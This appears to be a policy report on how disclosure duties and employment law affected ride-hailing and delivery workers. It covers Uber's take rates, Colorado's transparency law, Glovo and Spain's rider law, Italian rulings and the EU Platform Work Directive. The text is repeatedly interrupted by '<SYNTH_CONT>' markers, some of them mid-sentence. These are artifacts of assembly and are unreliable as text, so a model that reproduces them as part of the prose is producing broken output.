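Drivers complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

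A model of pay trained on 2021 trips scored 0.837 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored about −54 on 2023. The researchers infer that what drivers had learned about good times and places to work became much less useful. Pay still followed a pattern, since a model trained on 2023 data scored 0.886 on 2024, and drivers could probably learn the new pattern if Uber kept it stable.

Other results make even the break in 2023 less certain. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.787 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.833 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had made older trips useless for prediction, those models should have failed too. The extreme score for 2023 may partly reflect changes in Uber's data or an unstable model. The drivers' complaints are still evidence that pay felt less predictable, but the models do not measure how much less predictable it became.

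### What caused the fall in pay

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing because they had no comparable group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Its spread from London to other regions might have provided one, but Uber did not publish the dates, and most of the drivers worked in London.

Drivers at the workshop blamed an influx of new recruits for the longer waits. Longer waits could explain much of the fall in hourly pay even if the pricing formula had stayed the same. Uber has little reason to limit the number of drivers, since it does not pay for the time they spend waiting. One driver recalled that passengers struggled to get a car in the year before the change, so that year may have been unusually good for drivers. Over the longer period since 2016, real hourly pay was roughly flat.

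The size of the fall also depends on the price index. The researchers used the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than Britain's main consumer price index. With the main index, the 3% fall by Uber's definition might disappear, but the 14% fall by the tribunal's definition probably would not.

The 258 drivers were also volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and people unhappy with Uber were probably more likely to sign up. This could make the fall in pay look larger than it was, especially if drivers volunteered because their earnings had dropped. It is less of a concern for the trip-by-trip variation in take rates, which follows directly from the new system.

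TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes Uber as saying, "We do not recognise the figures in this report." Uber said its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or they work longer hours. Uber's statement included no hourly figure, although it has the records to calculate one for every driver.

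Worker Info Exchange estimated that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025, based on a rise in Uber's global commission from 20% to 30%. The audit doesn't support a claim that strong, because it found no such rise in the mean UK take rate up to 2024. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, says the audit shows that take rates "increased substantially". They did for many drivers and trips, but not on average.

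The audit measures what happened after dynamic pricing began. It cannot measure the effect of disclosure, because drivers had the same access rights before and after. Those rights did not prevent pay from getting worse, but they did let outsiders reconstruct fares that Uber had stopped showing to drivers and challenge the company's claim that its take rate was stable. Worker Info Exchange needed years of work to do this, often including complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

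### What Uber began to show drivers

In December 2024 Uber began giving UK drivers a weekly breakdown of the amount it kept. Uber says it did so in response to feedback from drivers and the GMB union. If so, organised drivers won this information, but not higher pay.

The weekly statement starts with all the fares a driver's passengers paid. It subtracts discounts, charges such as airport fees and tolls, and the driver's earnings, which include tips and holiday pay. Uber keeps the remainder and pays VAT out of it. The company tells drivers there is "no longer a direct link" between what passengers pay and what drivers earn.

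A driver who completes 60 trips in a week therefore learns only the total of the 60 fares. She can calculate Uber's overall share and notice if it rises, but she cannot tell whether Uber kept half of any particular fare, or whether it takes a larger share of airport runs than of short trips across town.

The statement also treats discounts differently from the audit. Suppose a trip is priced at £20, Uber gives the passenger £4 off, and the driver gets £12. Uber's statement would show that it kept £4. Binns and colleagues would count £8, because they treat the discount as something Uber chose to spend. Either method is defensible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable.

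Since December 2025, drivers' contracts have also included a range for Uber's fee, from 3% to 49% of the fare depending on the trip, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber reveals that service fees can reach up to 49%* (2025). Uber says this fee does not directly represent the amount it keeps. The range confirms that Uber can charge almost half the fare, but it gives drivers almost nothing to enforce, since fees of 10% and 45% would both comply.

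Brem, Uber's UK manager, told TaxiPoint that the company now keeps more of some fares and much less of others. Uber argues that this flexibility creates more trips for drivers. It may well, because a company that can accept a loss on one trip can serve passengers who would refuse a higher fare. But drivers need trip-level figures to judge whether the extra work makes up for a smaller share of the best fares.

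Uber's share seems to have grown in the first year after the weekly statements appeared. TaxiPoint's *Uber commission rises nearly 5% in one year period* reports that Worker Info Exchange found the average commission in Liverpool rose from 25.6% in 2024 to 30.4% in 2025, while real hourly earnings fell by 7.7%. It also reports that the organisation analysed more than 420,000 trips by 23 drivers in Newcastle and found a rise from 25.2% to 30.1%, with a 6.4% fall in real earnings. These samples are small and come from an organisation campaigning against dynamic pay, but they contain no sign that showing drivers the weekly figure restrained Uber from increasing it.

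### How pooled data helped bring about a law in Colorado

Drivers in Colorado could not use the GDPR, so researchers there found another way to get trip records. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a web tool they built with a local union to estimate Uber's take rate. They first considered putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report their fare. Union members objected that a driver could lose his account if a passenger complained. The researchers instead used Argyle, a company that retrieves gig workers' pay records when workers log in to their accounts through its service.

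The union recruited 45 drivers, whose files covered 76,625 trips between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, including tips, and Uber's average take rate was 30%. The take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. It was usually higher when high demand raised fares. The British audit also found that drivers tended to miss out on part of the highest fares.

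The two averages are not directly comparable. Calacci and colleagues removed every trip on which Uber lost money, which raises the American figure, while Binns and colleagues kept those trips. FairFare's sample was also small and came through a union.

Not all of the results helped the union. In a survey, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, when it kept 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. Organisers found averages less useful for their argument than extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber kept 80% or more. This is a reason to publish the whole distribution, since someone who saw only the worst trips would badly overestimate Uber's usual share.

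The union failed to get a transparency bill through the state legislature in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. In 2024, with FairFare's figures available, the legislature passed a new bill, which the governor signed in June. Organisers said the data had helped them negotiate and had influenced the bill's wording.

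Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. Their evaluation rests on an interview with two organisers. One of the researchers also worked part-time for the union, and the team acknowledges that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise the researchers. At most, pooled data helped drivers gain leverage over legislators, who then gave drivers a right to more data.

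### What Colorado requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) requires companies to disclose much more than Uber's weekly statement in Britain does. Since February 2025, companies have had to show the driver, on one screen after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Passengers see both amounts before they can tip. Companies must also give the driver a copy within 24 hours and keep it available for at least a year. With these records, a Colorado driver can calculate the take rate on any trip.

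The law also covers work allocation and dismissals:

- Before a driver accepts a trip, the company must show the pay, the estimated time and mileage, and how far away and in which direction the destination is.
- The company may not punish drivers for refusing offers by restricting later offers, support or their choice of area.
- A driver who loses her account must receive the reasons within 24 hours, except in cases of alleged assault or similar misconduct, and can ask for a review.

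A company that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 in damages to each driver or passenger affected, plus a $100 fine. If it failed to inform 10,000 drivers, the damages alone could reach $10 million, far more than the fine under Spain's rider law.

Uber sued to block the law, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The day before the law took effect, a federal judge refused to block it (Colorado Politics, 2025). Uber dropped the case in November 2025 after a settlement whose terms neither side disclosed (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law*, 2025).

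### Whether Colorado's law changed drivers' pay

The first visible change made some drivers worse off. Uber withdrew four benefits that drivers could earn through its rewards scheme, including telephone support and the option to work in a chosen part of Denver. Uber said the cuts resulted from complying with the law. Elliott Awatt, a driver who had campaigned for the law with his union, called them retaliation in Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks*.

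Both sides had a point. Uber had let drivers choose their area if they accepted a high proportion of trips, and the law forbids companies from restricting that choice because a driver refuses work. But Uber could have kept the benefit by changing the condition. The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' guidance on the law, *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025), says that a company may reserve priority support for drivers who complete 100 rides in three months. Either way, drivers lost the benefits because of the ban on punishing refusals, or Uber's reaction to it, not because they had learned how fares were split.

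Uber also warned that drivers would lose millions of dollars in tips because it could no longer let passengers tip during a trip. Awatt told Westword that his tips had stayed the same or risen, and he thought passengers tipped better once they saw the driver's share. This is only one driver's experience, but it suggests that disclosure could raise drivers' income without any change by Uber. Under the state's November 2025 guidance, companies may allow tips during or before a ride if they first show the expected split.

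Nobody appears to have published a study comparing drivers' pay before and after the law. Drivers were still dissatisfied a year later. In 2026 they packed legislative hearings to support a bill that would have guaranteed them at least 80% of each fare, after taxes and certain fees. A Senate committee rejected it 6–3 on 12 May, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026).

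Uber told legislators that it lost money on about a quarter of its Colorado rides and would have to double its prices if the bill passed. Some legislators also feared that higher prices would reduce demand and leave drivers with fewer trips. These objections concern the economics of a pay floor, and more transparency would not have removed them. The drivers had a forum and more information than before but did not get the rule they wanted.

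After a year of trip-by-trip disclosure, people still disagreed about what share of fares drivers received. The Sum & Substance cites studies in which drivers kept an average of 40% of fares, whereas FairFare's estimates for 2024 imply that Uber took about a quarter. Drivers could see the split on their own trips, but someone still had to collect many drivers' records to work out the typical split.

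Colorado's law may eventually let researchers track take rates without recruiting volunteers. Since August 2026, companies have had to send the state data every six months on each driver's pay, mileage and time on paid tasks, and on the fares and driver pay for a sample of one trip in a thousand. The data are public records, though a company may object before the state releases them. They don't cover the period before the law, so researchers would still need another source to measure its effect.

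### Studies of disclosure itself

A change at Lyft, Uber's main American rival, offers a better chance to measure the effect of showing drivers how each fare is split. Until February 2024, Lyft gave its drivers weekly totals, much as Uber does now in Britain. It then began to show the split for every trip, and at the same time guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after external fees. If a driver's passengers paid $1,000 after those fees and she had earned only $650, Lyft would owe her another $50.

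Lyft introduced the changes in major markets three months before the rest of the country. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used this delay and data on about 47 million rides to compare Los Angeles with two neighbouring markets. They estimate that the changes increased drivers' weekly hours on Lyft by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the method. Drivers also earned more per hour and per trip.

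These are the most encouraging results for drivers, but they may be due more to the guarantee than to disclosure. No group of drivers got the new information without the guarantee. The increase was greatest among drivers who had previously received a smaller share of fares, as one would expect if the guarantee attracted them. Li and colleagues infer the separate effects of disclosure and the guarantee from such differences between drivers, which is weaker evidence than testing each change on its own. Lyft also acted voluntarily, so the study cannot show that a legal duty to disclose would have made it raise pay.

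A simulation comes closer to isolating the effect of disclosure. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) modelled Manhattan with 500 drivers, each an AI agent trying to maximise its own income. The platform offered payments to idle drivers who moved to areas that needed more cars. The agents received a plain-language explanation of the rules in some simulations, as detailed as the EU's Platform Work Directive requires, and no explanation in others.

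The agents refused about 25% of the offers to move when they were given the explanation, and about 80% when they weren't. The explanation reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% when the platform sent drivers to places where it had just failed to serve passengers, but did not change profit when the platform planned moves from a forecast of demand. This is some evidence that drivers who know the rules won't necessarily exploit them at the platform's expense.

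Real drivers, unlike these agents, may not read the rules or may distrust the company that wrote them. Wang and Fielbaum also used the same fare, commission and compensation rules whether or not the agents received the explanation. The agents could use the explanation to choose better among the platform's offers, but they could not bargain for better ones.

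## Whether disclosure or employment law and sanctions moved the companies

Both measures in Spain's rider law took effect on 12 August 2021. Glovo's refusal to employ its riders cost it more than €200 million, and it eventually agreed to employ them. At Uber Eats, no union had asked for information about the algorithm by January 2024. Spain is a good place to start asking which legal pressures changed what companies did, because the same unions were dealing with the same companies under the same law.

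### How Glovo came to employ its riders

Riders were fighting Glovo over employment before Article 64.4.d gave works councils any right to ask about its software. The Labour Inspectorate concluded early on that platforms owed social security contributions for their riders, and CCOO and UGT filed more than 50 lawsuits, according to Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues. This litigation led the Supreme Court to rule on 25 September 2020 that a Glovo rider was an employee. The judges relied largely on facts any rider could have described, such as Glovo's control of prices and how customer ratings affected who got work. Article 64.4.d cannot have helped, since it came later. Riders could already make access requests under the GDPR, but Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues do not credit such requests with the victory.

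The rider law then spared riders from proving their employment status one by one. It presumes they are employees if a company organises and controls their work through algorithmic management, so using dispatch software became a sign of employment in itself. Glovo responded by redesigning its app and giving employment contracts to only about 2,000 of its roughly 12,000 riders, according to *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026). Glovo argued that the others could refuse orders and choose their own hours.

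That decision left Glovo with €205 million in fines and unpaid contributions, and inspectors regularised the status of 41,000 workers. Both figures come from press reports of Labour Ministry statements. Glovo's total is about €13,700 for each of the 15,000 riders it later said it would have to reclassify. It is also more than 27,000 times the maximum fine for withholding algorithm information from a works council, although part of it is contributions that any employer would have had to pay.

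Glovo still did not change its model. Spain then amended its Criminal Code to allow prison sentences of six months to six years for employers who impose illegal conditions by hiring people without an employment contract, or who carry on after an official order or sanction. After a complaint from prosecutors, a Barcelona court summoned Óscar Pierre, Glovo's co-founder and chief executive, to testify in December 2024. The day before he was due to appear, Glovo announced it would employ its riders. Pierre said he wanted to guarantee "social peace" and maintained the old system had been legal, according to Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026).

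The timing suggests that the criminal case was decisive. Glovo had been able to treat fines as a cost of doing business, but the criminal case meant that Pierre could go to prison. Glovo was also under other pressures. In November 2024 Just Eat sued it for unfair competition and demanded €295 million. *Riders on the Storm* (Dolado, Jáñez and Wellschmied, 2025) connects the announcement to a European Commission investigation into possible anti-competitive practices. Any of these pressures might have been enough, or Glovo may have changed course because they all came at once. All of them came from employment or competition law, and there is no sign that a request for information about the algorithm played a part.

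*El juez sienta en el banquillo al fundador de Glovo* (Solé Altimira, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the judge closed his investigation and moved Pierre a step closer to trial, as prosecutors and the union CGT had asked. According to the judge, inspectors had asked Glovo to show that it had recognised its riders as employees, and Glovo replied only that its original relationship with them had ended. He also cited Glovo's algorithmic management as a means of controlling the work. Knowledge of the software therefore supported the case, but the judge's account relies on earlier court rulings and the inspectors' inquiries.

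In July, Pierre's lawyers asked for the case to be dropped and accused the Labour Inspectorate of "possible secondary motivations", according to Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026). No court has yet decided whether he committed a crime.

### Exits, subcontractors and disputed elections

Some companies avoided employing riders themselves. Deliveroo left Spain, where it had more than 3,000 riders. Uber Eats used delivery firms, known as fleets, which employed the riders.

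*An incomplete double movement* (Vieira, 2025) draws on 36 interviews with couriers, dispatchers, union leaders and labour inspectors, and 66 hours of observing couriers in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia, all carried out between July 2022 and January 2024. At the end of 2022 Uber Eats partly returned to using self-employed riders, because it considered a large rival's refusal to obey the law unfair competition. It ended its contracts with several fleets, some of which laid off their riders. Two interviewees said other fleets had forced riders to accept shorter hours.

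Uber Eats has since reversed course again. More than 14,000 of its riders became employees between January and October 2026, according to Ruiz Cercas, before its accord with the unions covered the rest. The presumption of employment had been in force the whole time; the changes were in how far inspectors enforced it and whether Uber Eats had to compete with a company that ignored it. UGT credits negotiation and constant pressure on the company and politicians.

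The fleets also weakened collective bargaining. Uber Eats told unions to negotiate with each fleet separately, and by January 2024 the unions and fleets had signed no agreements. Each fleet instead applied an existing agreement of its choice, usually one for couriers or hospitality. As a result, some riders had to buy and maintain their own equipment and received no extra pay for nights or weekends.

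At Glovo, employed riders still had to establish works councils before they could use Article 64.4.d. The council in the Basque province of Álava first met management in June 2026. The one in neighbouring Bizkaia was formed on 29 July, when the right to information was almost five years old. Workers there had first gone to court to have the province recognised as a single workplace (Ferreras, 2026, *Los trabajadores de Glovo se organizan en Euskadi*).

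The Basque union ELA says an external fleet company working for Glovo and Uber Eats tried to get a friendly union elected. Workers alleged threats, and offers of protective equipment to people who agreed not to stand for ELA, according to El Salto's *ELA denuncia presiones en una flota externa de Glovo y Uber Eats* (2026). ELA wants the election annulled and says an arbitrator ruled in its favour. If ELA's allegations are true, the company was influencing who would be entitled to question it about its algorithms.

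### The effect on jobs and pay

The number of delivery riders with employment contracts doubled from 5,464 in May 2021 to 10,980 in August 2022. Part of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because demand for deliveries was growing. Dolado and colleagues put the total number of riders at about 25,000 just before the law and 35,000 in 2024.

To separate the law's effect from this growth, they built an economic model in which riders choose between self-employment, employment and unemployment. In the model, fines make each order more expensive for platforms that refuse to employ riders, so those platforms handle fewer orders. Their riders wait longer between deliveries and earn less per hour. Some look for jobs as employees, but there aren't enough vacancies for all of them. Employees don't gain either, because worse conditions in self-employment weaken their bargaining position.

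| Outcome in the model | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed riders | 66% | 53% |
| Employed riders | 24% | 30% |
| Unemployed riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average hourly pay, self-employed | €5.80 | €5.40 |
| Average hourly pay, employed | €6.80 | €6.70 |

Dolado and colleagues estimate that the average rider lost the equivalent of 3.4% of lifetime consumption. They also find that cutting the payroll tax employers pay for riders from 29% to 8% would have kept unemployment at 10% and left the average rider better off than before the law.

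These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The researchers chose the size of the fines so that the model reproduced the 11-point fall in the share of orders handled by platforms that resisted the law. They therefore attributed the whole fall to sanctions, although Just Eat may have gained customers for other reasons. Some of the data on pay and hours come from an online survey of only 162 riders. The model counts anyone who leaves delivery work as unemployed, although some would have found other jobs. It also leaves out benefits such as better health protection.

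The model also covers a period when Glovo and Uber Eats, the two largest platforms that opposed the law, still used self-employed riders. It provides little evidence about what happened after they switched to employment, and none about the right to information, which the researchers did not include.

### What employment did not change

The couriers Vieira interviewed at Just Eat and Uber Eats had permanent contracts, a fixed basic wage and paid holidays. Software still set much of the pace of their work. Uber Eats expected couriers to deliver at least two orders an hour on average, hand over each order within seven minutes of reaching the customer's area, and refuse none without a good reason. Couriers who fell short could receive a "strike", which usually meant a pay deduction. Several strikes could lead to dismissal.

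Riders could do little about the first target because the app decided how many orders they got. When riders asked how orders were assigned, the fleets' dispatchers said that Uber Eats' algorithm decided and that they did not know its criteria, which dispatchers confirmed to Vieira. Some riders received orders in the last minutes of a shift and then worked up to 40 minutes longer without pay. A works council could have used the dispatch rules to investigate both complaints, but it would have faced the same problem as ride-hailing drivers, because the employer does not run the software.

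Just Eat measured how long each delivery took. Vieira found no case in which the company dismissed a rider for poor times, but most interviewees thought slow riders were less likely to get extra hours or a longer contract. One said that riders with poor figures stayed at 16 hours a week and earned €500 a month. Another said he rode more slowly in the rain because he was afraid, and that this made his figures worse.

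A separate law was more effective against extreme heat. In 2023 Spain banned outdoor work at dangerously high temperatures unless employers adequately protect their workers, and Vieira's interviewees said that delivery work stopped on such days. A ban like this can protect riders even if they don't know how the software scores them. There was no equivalent rule for rain. *Denuncian a Glovo ante la Inspección de Trabajo* (Ferreras, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CCOO complained to the Labour Inspectorate that Glovo had kept riders working in Bizkaia during a rain alert. CCOO also complained about the subcontractor Fliits and said that some workers had been punished for taking shelter.

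The right to information had not been properly tested, so this does not show that it failed. Union representatives told Vieira that they had not asked for details of Uber Eats' algorithm because faulty payslips and work equipment were more urgent, and because they felt unprepared for a technical discussion. They gave similar reasons for not pressing Just Eat to set up the algorithm committee provided for in their agreement.

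The inspectorate was no better prepared. In 2022 an official told Vieira that it had received no complaints about algorithm transparency and had not trained its staff on the subject. "I wouldn't know what to do," the official said. Eighteen months later, a second official said that nothing had changed and that inspectors could not tell whether a company's information was accurate. By January 2024 nobody had brought a court case over algorithmic management at either Just Eat or Uber Eats.

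| | Presumption of employment | Right to algorithm information |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforced it | Labour inspectors, unions, prosecutors and courts | Works councils had to ask first, and inspectors lacked training |
| Cost of refusing | €205 million for Glovo in fines and contributions, plus a criminal case | A fine of up to €7,500, and possible damages |
| Change in company behaviour | Glovo and Uber Eats moved to employed riders | No known change to a dispatch, rating or pay rule |

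### Italy's bans and orders

On 16 December 2019, three Bologna branches of the Italian union confederation CGIL sued Deliveroo under a law that lets unions bring discrimination claims, as the order of the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) records. They objected to its shift-booking system. Deliveroo's algorithm, known as Frank, scored riders on reliability and participation, and those with the highest scores chose shifts first, according to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020).

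If reliability is the share of booked shifts that a rider works, a rider who books ten shifts and strikes during two of them scores 80%. A colleague who works all ten scores 100% and gets first choice of the next week's shifts. The Frank algorithm would therefore penalize the striker even if it had no data on why she missed her shifts.

On 31 December 2020 the court held that the system was discriminatory because it could penalise riders who missed work to strike or for other legally protected reasons. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions damages. In a commentary on the ruling, Fava describes Frank as an algorithm that Deliveroo had "previously" used. Deliveroo had therefore stopped using the system, but may have done so before the judgment. The lawsuit or commercial reasons could have prompted that decision.

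Discrimination law also gives companies a reason to disclose. Under EU rules, once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove there was none. A platform that refuses to explain its ranking then risks losing the case. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, calls the ban on discrimination a powerful tool for getting employers to make their algorithms transparent. The Bologna unions could start with the harm and leave Deliveroo to defend its ranking rule, whereas a works council in Spain asks for the rule first and then looks for harm.

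According to Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* (2021), a Palermo court considered in November 2020 whether a platform's software restricted riders' freedom to decide when to work, which would suggest that they were employees. In 2023 the city's labour court ruled against Uber Eats and Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, for refusing to give unions information about their algorithms, which it treated as anti-union conduct. The companies could comply with the 2023 ruling without changing their software, as with the Amsterdam judgments.

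In November 2023 a Palermo court found that an algorithm could discriminate on several grounds at once, as Carinci notes. The case would be the clearest Italian example of disclosure leading to leverage if the unions used information from the earlier cases to win it, but it is unclear whether they used it.

Italy's data protection authority meanwhile inspected Foodinho and fined it €2.6 million in June 2021, in its first decision about riders. The authority also ordered Foodinho to change how it processed riders' data and to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). That summer the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million for telling riders too little about how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts. JD Supra reports that Deliveroo also had to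 check regularly that the algorithms' results were accurate.

Foodinho's first fine did not solve the problem. The authority investigated again after learning that the company had deactivated a rider's account following a fatal crash in 2022, and after IT experts reported their own findings. It found that Foodinho had been sending riders' locations to other companies without their knowledge. Until August 2023, it did so even when riders were not working, according to Stasio's *The Italian supervisory authority has fined Foodinho 5 million euros*.

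Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) is the authority's second decision against Foodinho. The authority fined the company €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders and banned it from using facial recognition to check their identity, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). The fine comes to about €143 per rider. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that Foodinho also had to revise the messages it sends when it blocks an account and prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings.

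Foodinho had stopped sharing off-duty riders' locations more than a year before this decision. The investigation may have prompted that change, which improved riders' privacy but did not affect their pay or share of deliveries. The authority's orders about ratings and deactivation could affect their work more. According to the University of Padua's Centro Diritti Umani, the authority later extended the deadline for complying with those orders from 60 days to 150. It could impose further penalties if Foodinho did not comply. There is no public evidence of how deliveries or shifts were distributed before and after the decision, so it is unclear whether riders benefited.

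### The limits of employment status in the Netherlands

Dutch drivers had early success with employment law. In September 2021, in a case brought by the trade union FNV, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber drivers were employees and that the taxi industry's collective agreement covered them. The court called Uber's algorithmic management a "modern relationship of authority", according to Eurofound. It also relied on Uber's control of fares and on how ratings influenced who got rides.

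Disclosure probably contributed little to FNV's victory over Uber. Drivers did not win a right to information about Uber's matching and pricing until 2023, and FNV did not need to know Uber's formulas to show that the company exercised authority over drivers.

On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the drivers in the case. It followed a 2025 Dutch Supreme Court ruling that judges must give full weight to how far a worker behaves like an entrepreneur. According to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), the drivers had invested in their own cars, set their own hours, could refuse rides and bore financial risks, and many used several apps. The court added that other Uber drivers might still be employees, depending on their circumstances.

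A more detailed explanation of Uber's algorithm would not have changed who owned the cars. Records from access requests might help some drivers, for example by showing that someone worked 50 hours a week for Uber and lost work after refusing rides. They might equally help Uber by showing that another driver refused half her offers without consequence. In Spain, the platform has to prove that a delivery rider is not an employee, so gaps in the evidence count against it. After the Dutch ruling, a union that wants employee status for all Uber drivers may have to win it one group at a time.

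Drivers without employee status still have GDPR rights, and the two drivers who won daily penalties from Uber in 2023 relied on those rights. Access requests may therefore be most useful to Dutch drivers where employment law does not help them.

### Which pressures caused the changes

Employment law and its enforcement explain by far the best why Glovo and Uber Eats began employing their riders. Both companies used self-employed riders for as long as they thought they could, and changed after inspectors intervened. They would almost certainly have done the same if Spain had passed the presumption of employment without the disclosure duty in Article 64.4.d. With that duty alone, most of their riders would have had no works council to use it.

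The case that disclosure changed pay and work allocation is much weaker. Employment gave riders a wage and paid leave, but the couriers Vieira met still did not know how the software assigned orders. Deliveroo stopped using its Frank algorithm, possibly because of discrimination law.

Italy also shows why the effects of disclosure duties and sanctions are hard to separate. The authority fined Deliveroo partly because it had not explained its algorithms to riders. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists the GDPR breaches found in the authority's 2024 decision against Foodinho, which include breaches of the duty to give notice (Article 13) and the safeguards for automated decisions (Article 22). If Foodinho now treats riders better, a disclosure duty and a €5 million fine will both have contributed.

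Workers and authorities also depended on each other for facts. In Spain, riders' complaints led to investigations in which inspectors could demand records from companies. In Italy, a report about one closed account and the work of outside experts helped start an investigation that covered 35,000 riders. People could prompt these investigations without a full account of the algorithm, and the authorities did not need their permission to inspect the companies. Inspectors might still find a case easier to prove if a works council had first obtained the dispatch rules, but nobody in Spain seems to have tried this by early 2024.

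The comparison between the two parts of the rider law is therefore lopsided. The employment rules had trained inspectors, large penalties and a decade of litigation over platform work behind them, while hardly anyone had used the right to information about algorithms. The comparison shows that this right achieved little when unions did not exercise it and inspectors did not know how to enforce it. A fairer test would need works councils that ask for the algorithms' rules, experts who can check the answers, and penalties closer to those Glovo faced for misclassifying its riders.

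## What follows for laws that require AI transparency

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), may provide a fairer test of disclosure. It entitles riders and drivers to more information than the rider law does, makes large platforms pay for experts whom workers' representatives choose, and raises the maximum fine from thousands of euros to millions. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but most missed the deadline.

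### Five questions for any disclosure law

Workers got stuck at different points between disclosure and leverage, so lawmakers who want the next duty to work better have five questions to settle:

1. Who receives the information? Glovo's self-employed riders had no works council, and the drivers at Moove Cars worked for a company that did not run the software.
2. Can they check it? One driver's file does not show how the software treated everyone else.
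3. Who pays for expertise? Spanish union representatives left the algorithms alone partly because they felt unprepared for a technical discussion.
4. What can they do with it? Just Eat's algorithm committee was supposed to discuss the software, but it had not started work more than three years later.
5. What does refusal cost? The rider law's maximum fine is €7,500, while the Amsterdam court charged Uber €4,000 a day.

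A strong provision in one part of a transparency law cannot make up for a weak one in another. For example, a large fine achieves little if the platform can avoid it by sending a document that nobody understands.

### Who would receive what

Under Article 9 of the directive, a platform must describe the kinds of decisions its software takes or supports, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. It must also give its grounds for closing accounts and refusing payment. The word "supports" closes a loophole in the GDPR. Uber argued in Amsterdam that it did not have to explain its software because employees had approved each dismissal. That argument would fail under the directive, because software that flags a driver supports the employees' decision. The directive also expressly covers the pricing of individual jobs, including dynamic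 pricing.

Each worker must receive a concise version by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever she asks. She can also request the detailed version. Workers' representatives get the detailed version before the platform starts using a system or changes it in a way that affects working conditions, which settles the timing question the rider law left open.

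Platforms can still be vague about weights. "Relative importance" might mean a percentage, or only a statement that proximity matters more than availability. In the earlier example, that statement is true whether proximity counts for 52% or 60% of the score, but Bilal gets the order at 52% and Ana gets it at 60%, so a works council that wants to negotiate the weight needs the exact percentage.

Self-employed workers get many of the same rights as employees, but not the collective ones.

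| Right under the directive | Employees | Self-employed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the software | Yes | Yes |
| A human decision before the platform closes an account | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review of decisions | Yes | Yes, unless they are "business users" |
| Portable data, including ratings | Yes | Yes |
| Consultation before the platform introduces or substantially changes a system | Through their representatives | No |
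| An expert to assist their representatives | Yes | No |
| Assessment of the software's risks to health and safety | Yes | No |

In the directive's preamble, the European Union acknowledges that algorithms affect self-employed people's earning opportunities much as they affect employees'. The directive doesn't give self-employed people a right to consultation, because EU law reserves that right for workers. A self-employed rider could therefore find out how much peak hours count, but the platform would not have to consult anyone on her behalf before making them count for more. As Wang notes, "business users" have to rely on the complaint procedures in the Platform to Business Regulation instead.

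Drivers at intermediary companies gain more. The directive counts them as platform workers even though their contract is with the intermediary, and it requires the platform to inform them. Uber would have to tell a Moove Cars driver how it assigns trips, and give her written reasons if it blocked her account. Article 3 requires governments to give such drivers the same protection as people who contract directly with the platform, including by making both companies liable where appropriate.

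Each country decides how to do this, and the directive doesn't require Uber to bargain with Moove Cars' employees. EU lawmakers seem to expect difficulties, because they told the European Commission to pay particular attention to intermediaries when it reviews the directive by December 2029.

### Data and experts to check the answers

Checking a platform's description requires records, and the ones Spanish riders received through access requests were very uneven. The GDPR's right to data portability covers only data that a worker "provided". The directive extends it to data generated by her work, including ratings and reviews. It also requires platforms to give workers free tools for obtaining this data and, if a worker asks, to send it directly to a third party, such as her union.

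Such transfers could spare organisations like Worker Info Exchange much of the correspondence that preceded the audit of Uber's pay. These organisations would still need volunteers, and a platform might argue that the fare is the passenger's data and withhold it, which would prevent drivers from calculating the platform's take rate.

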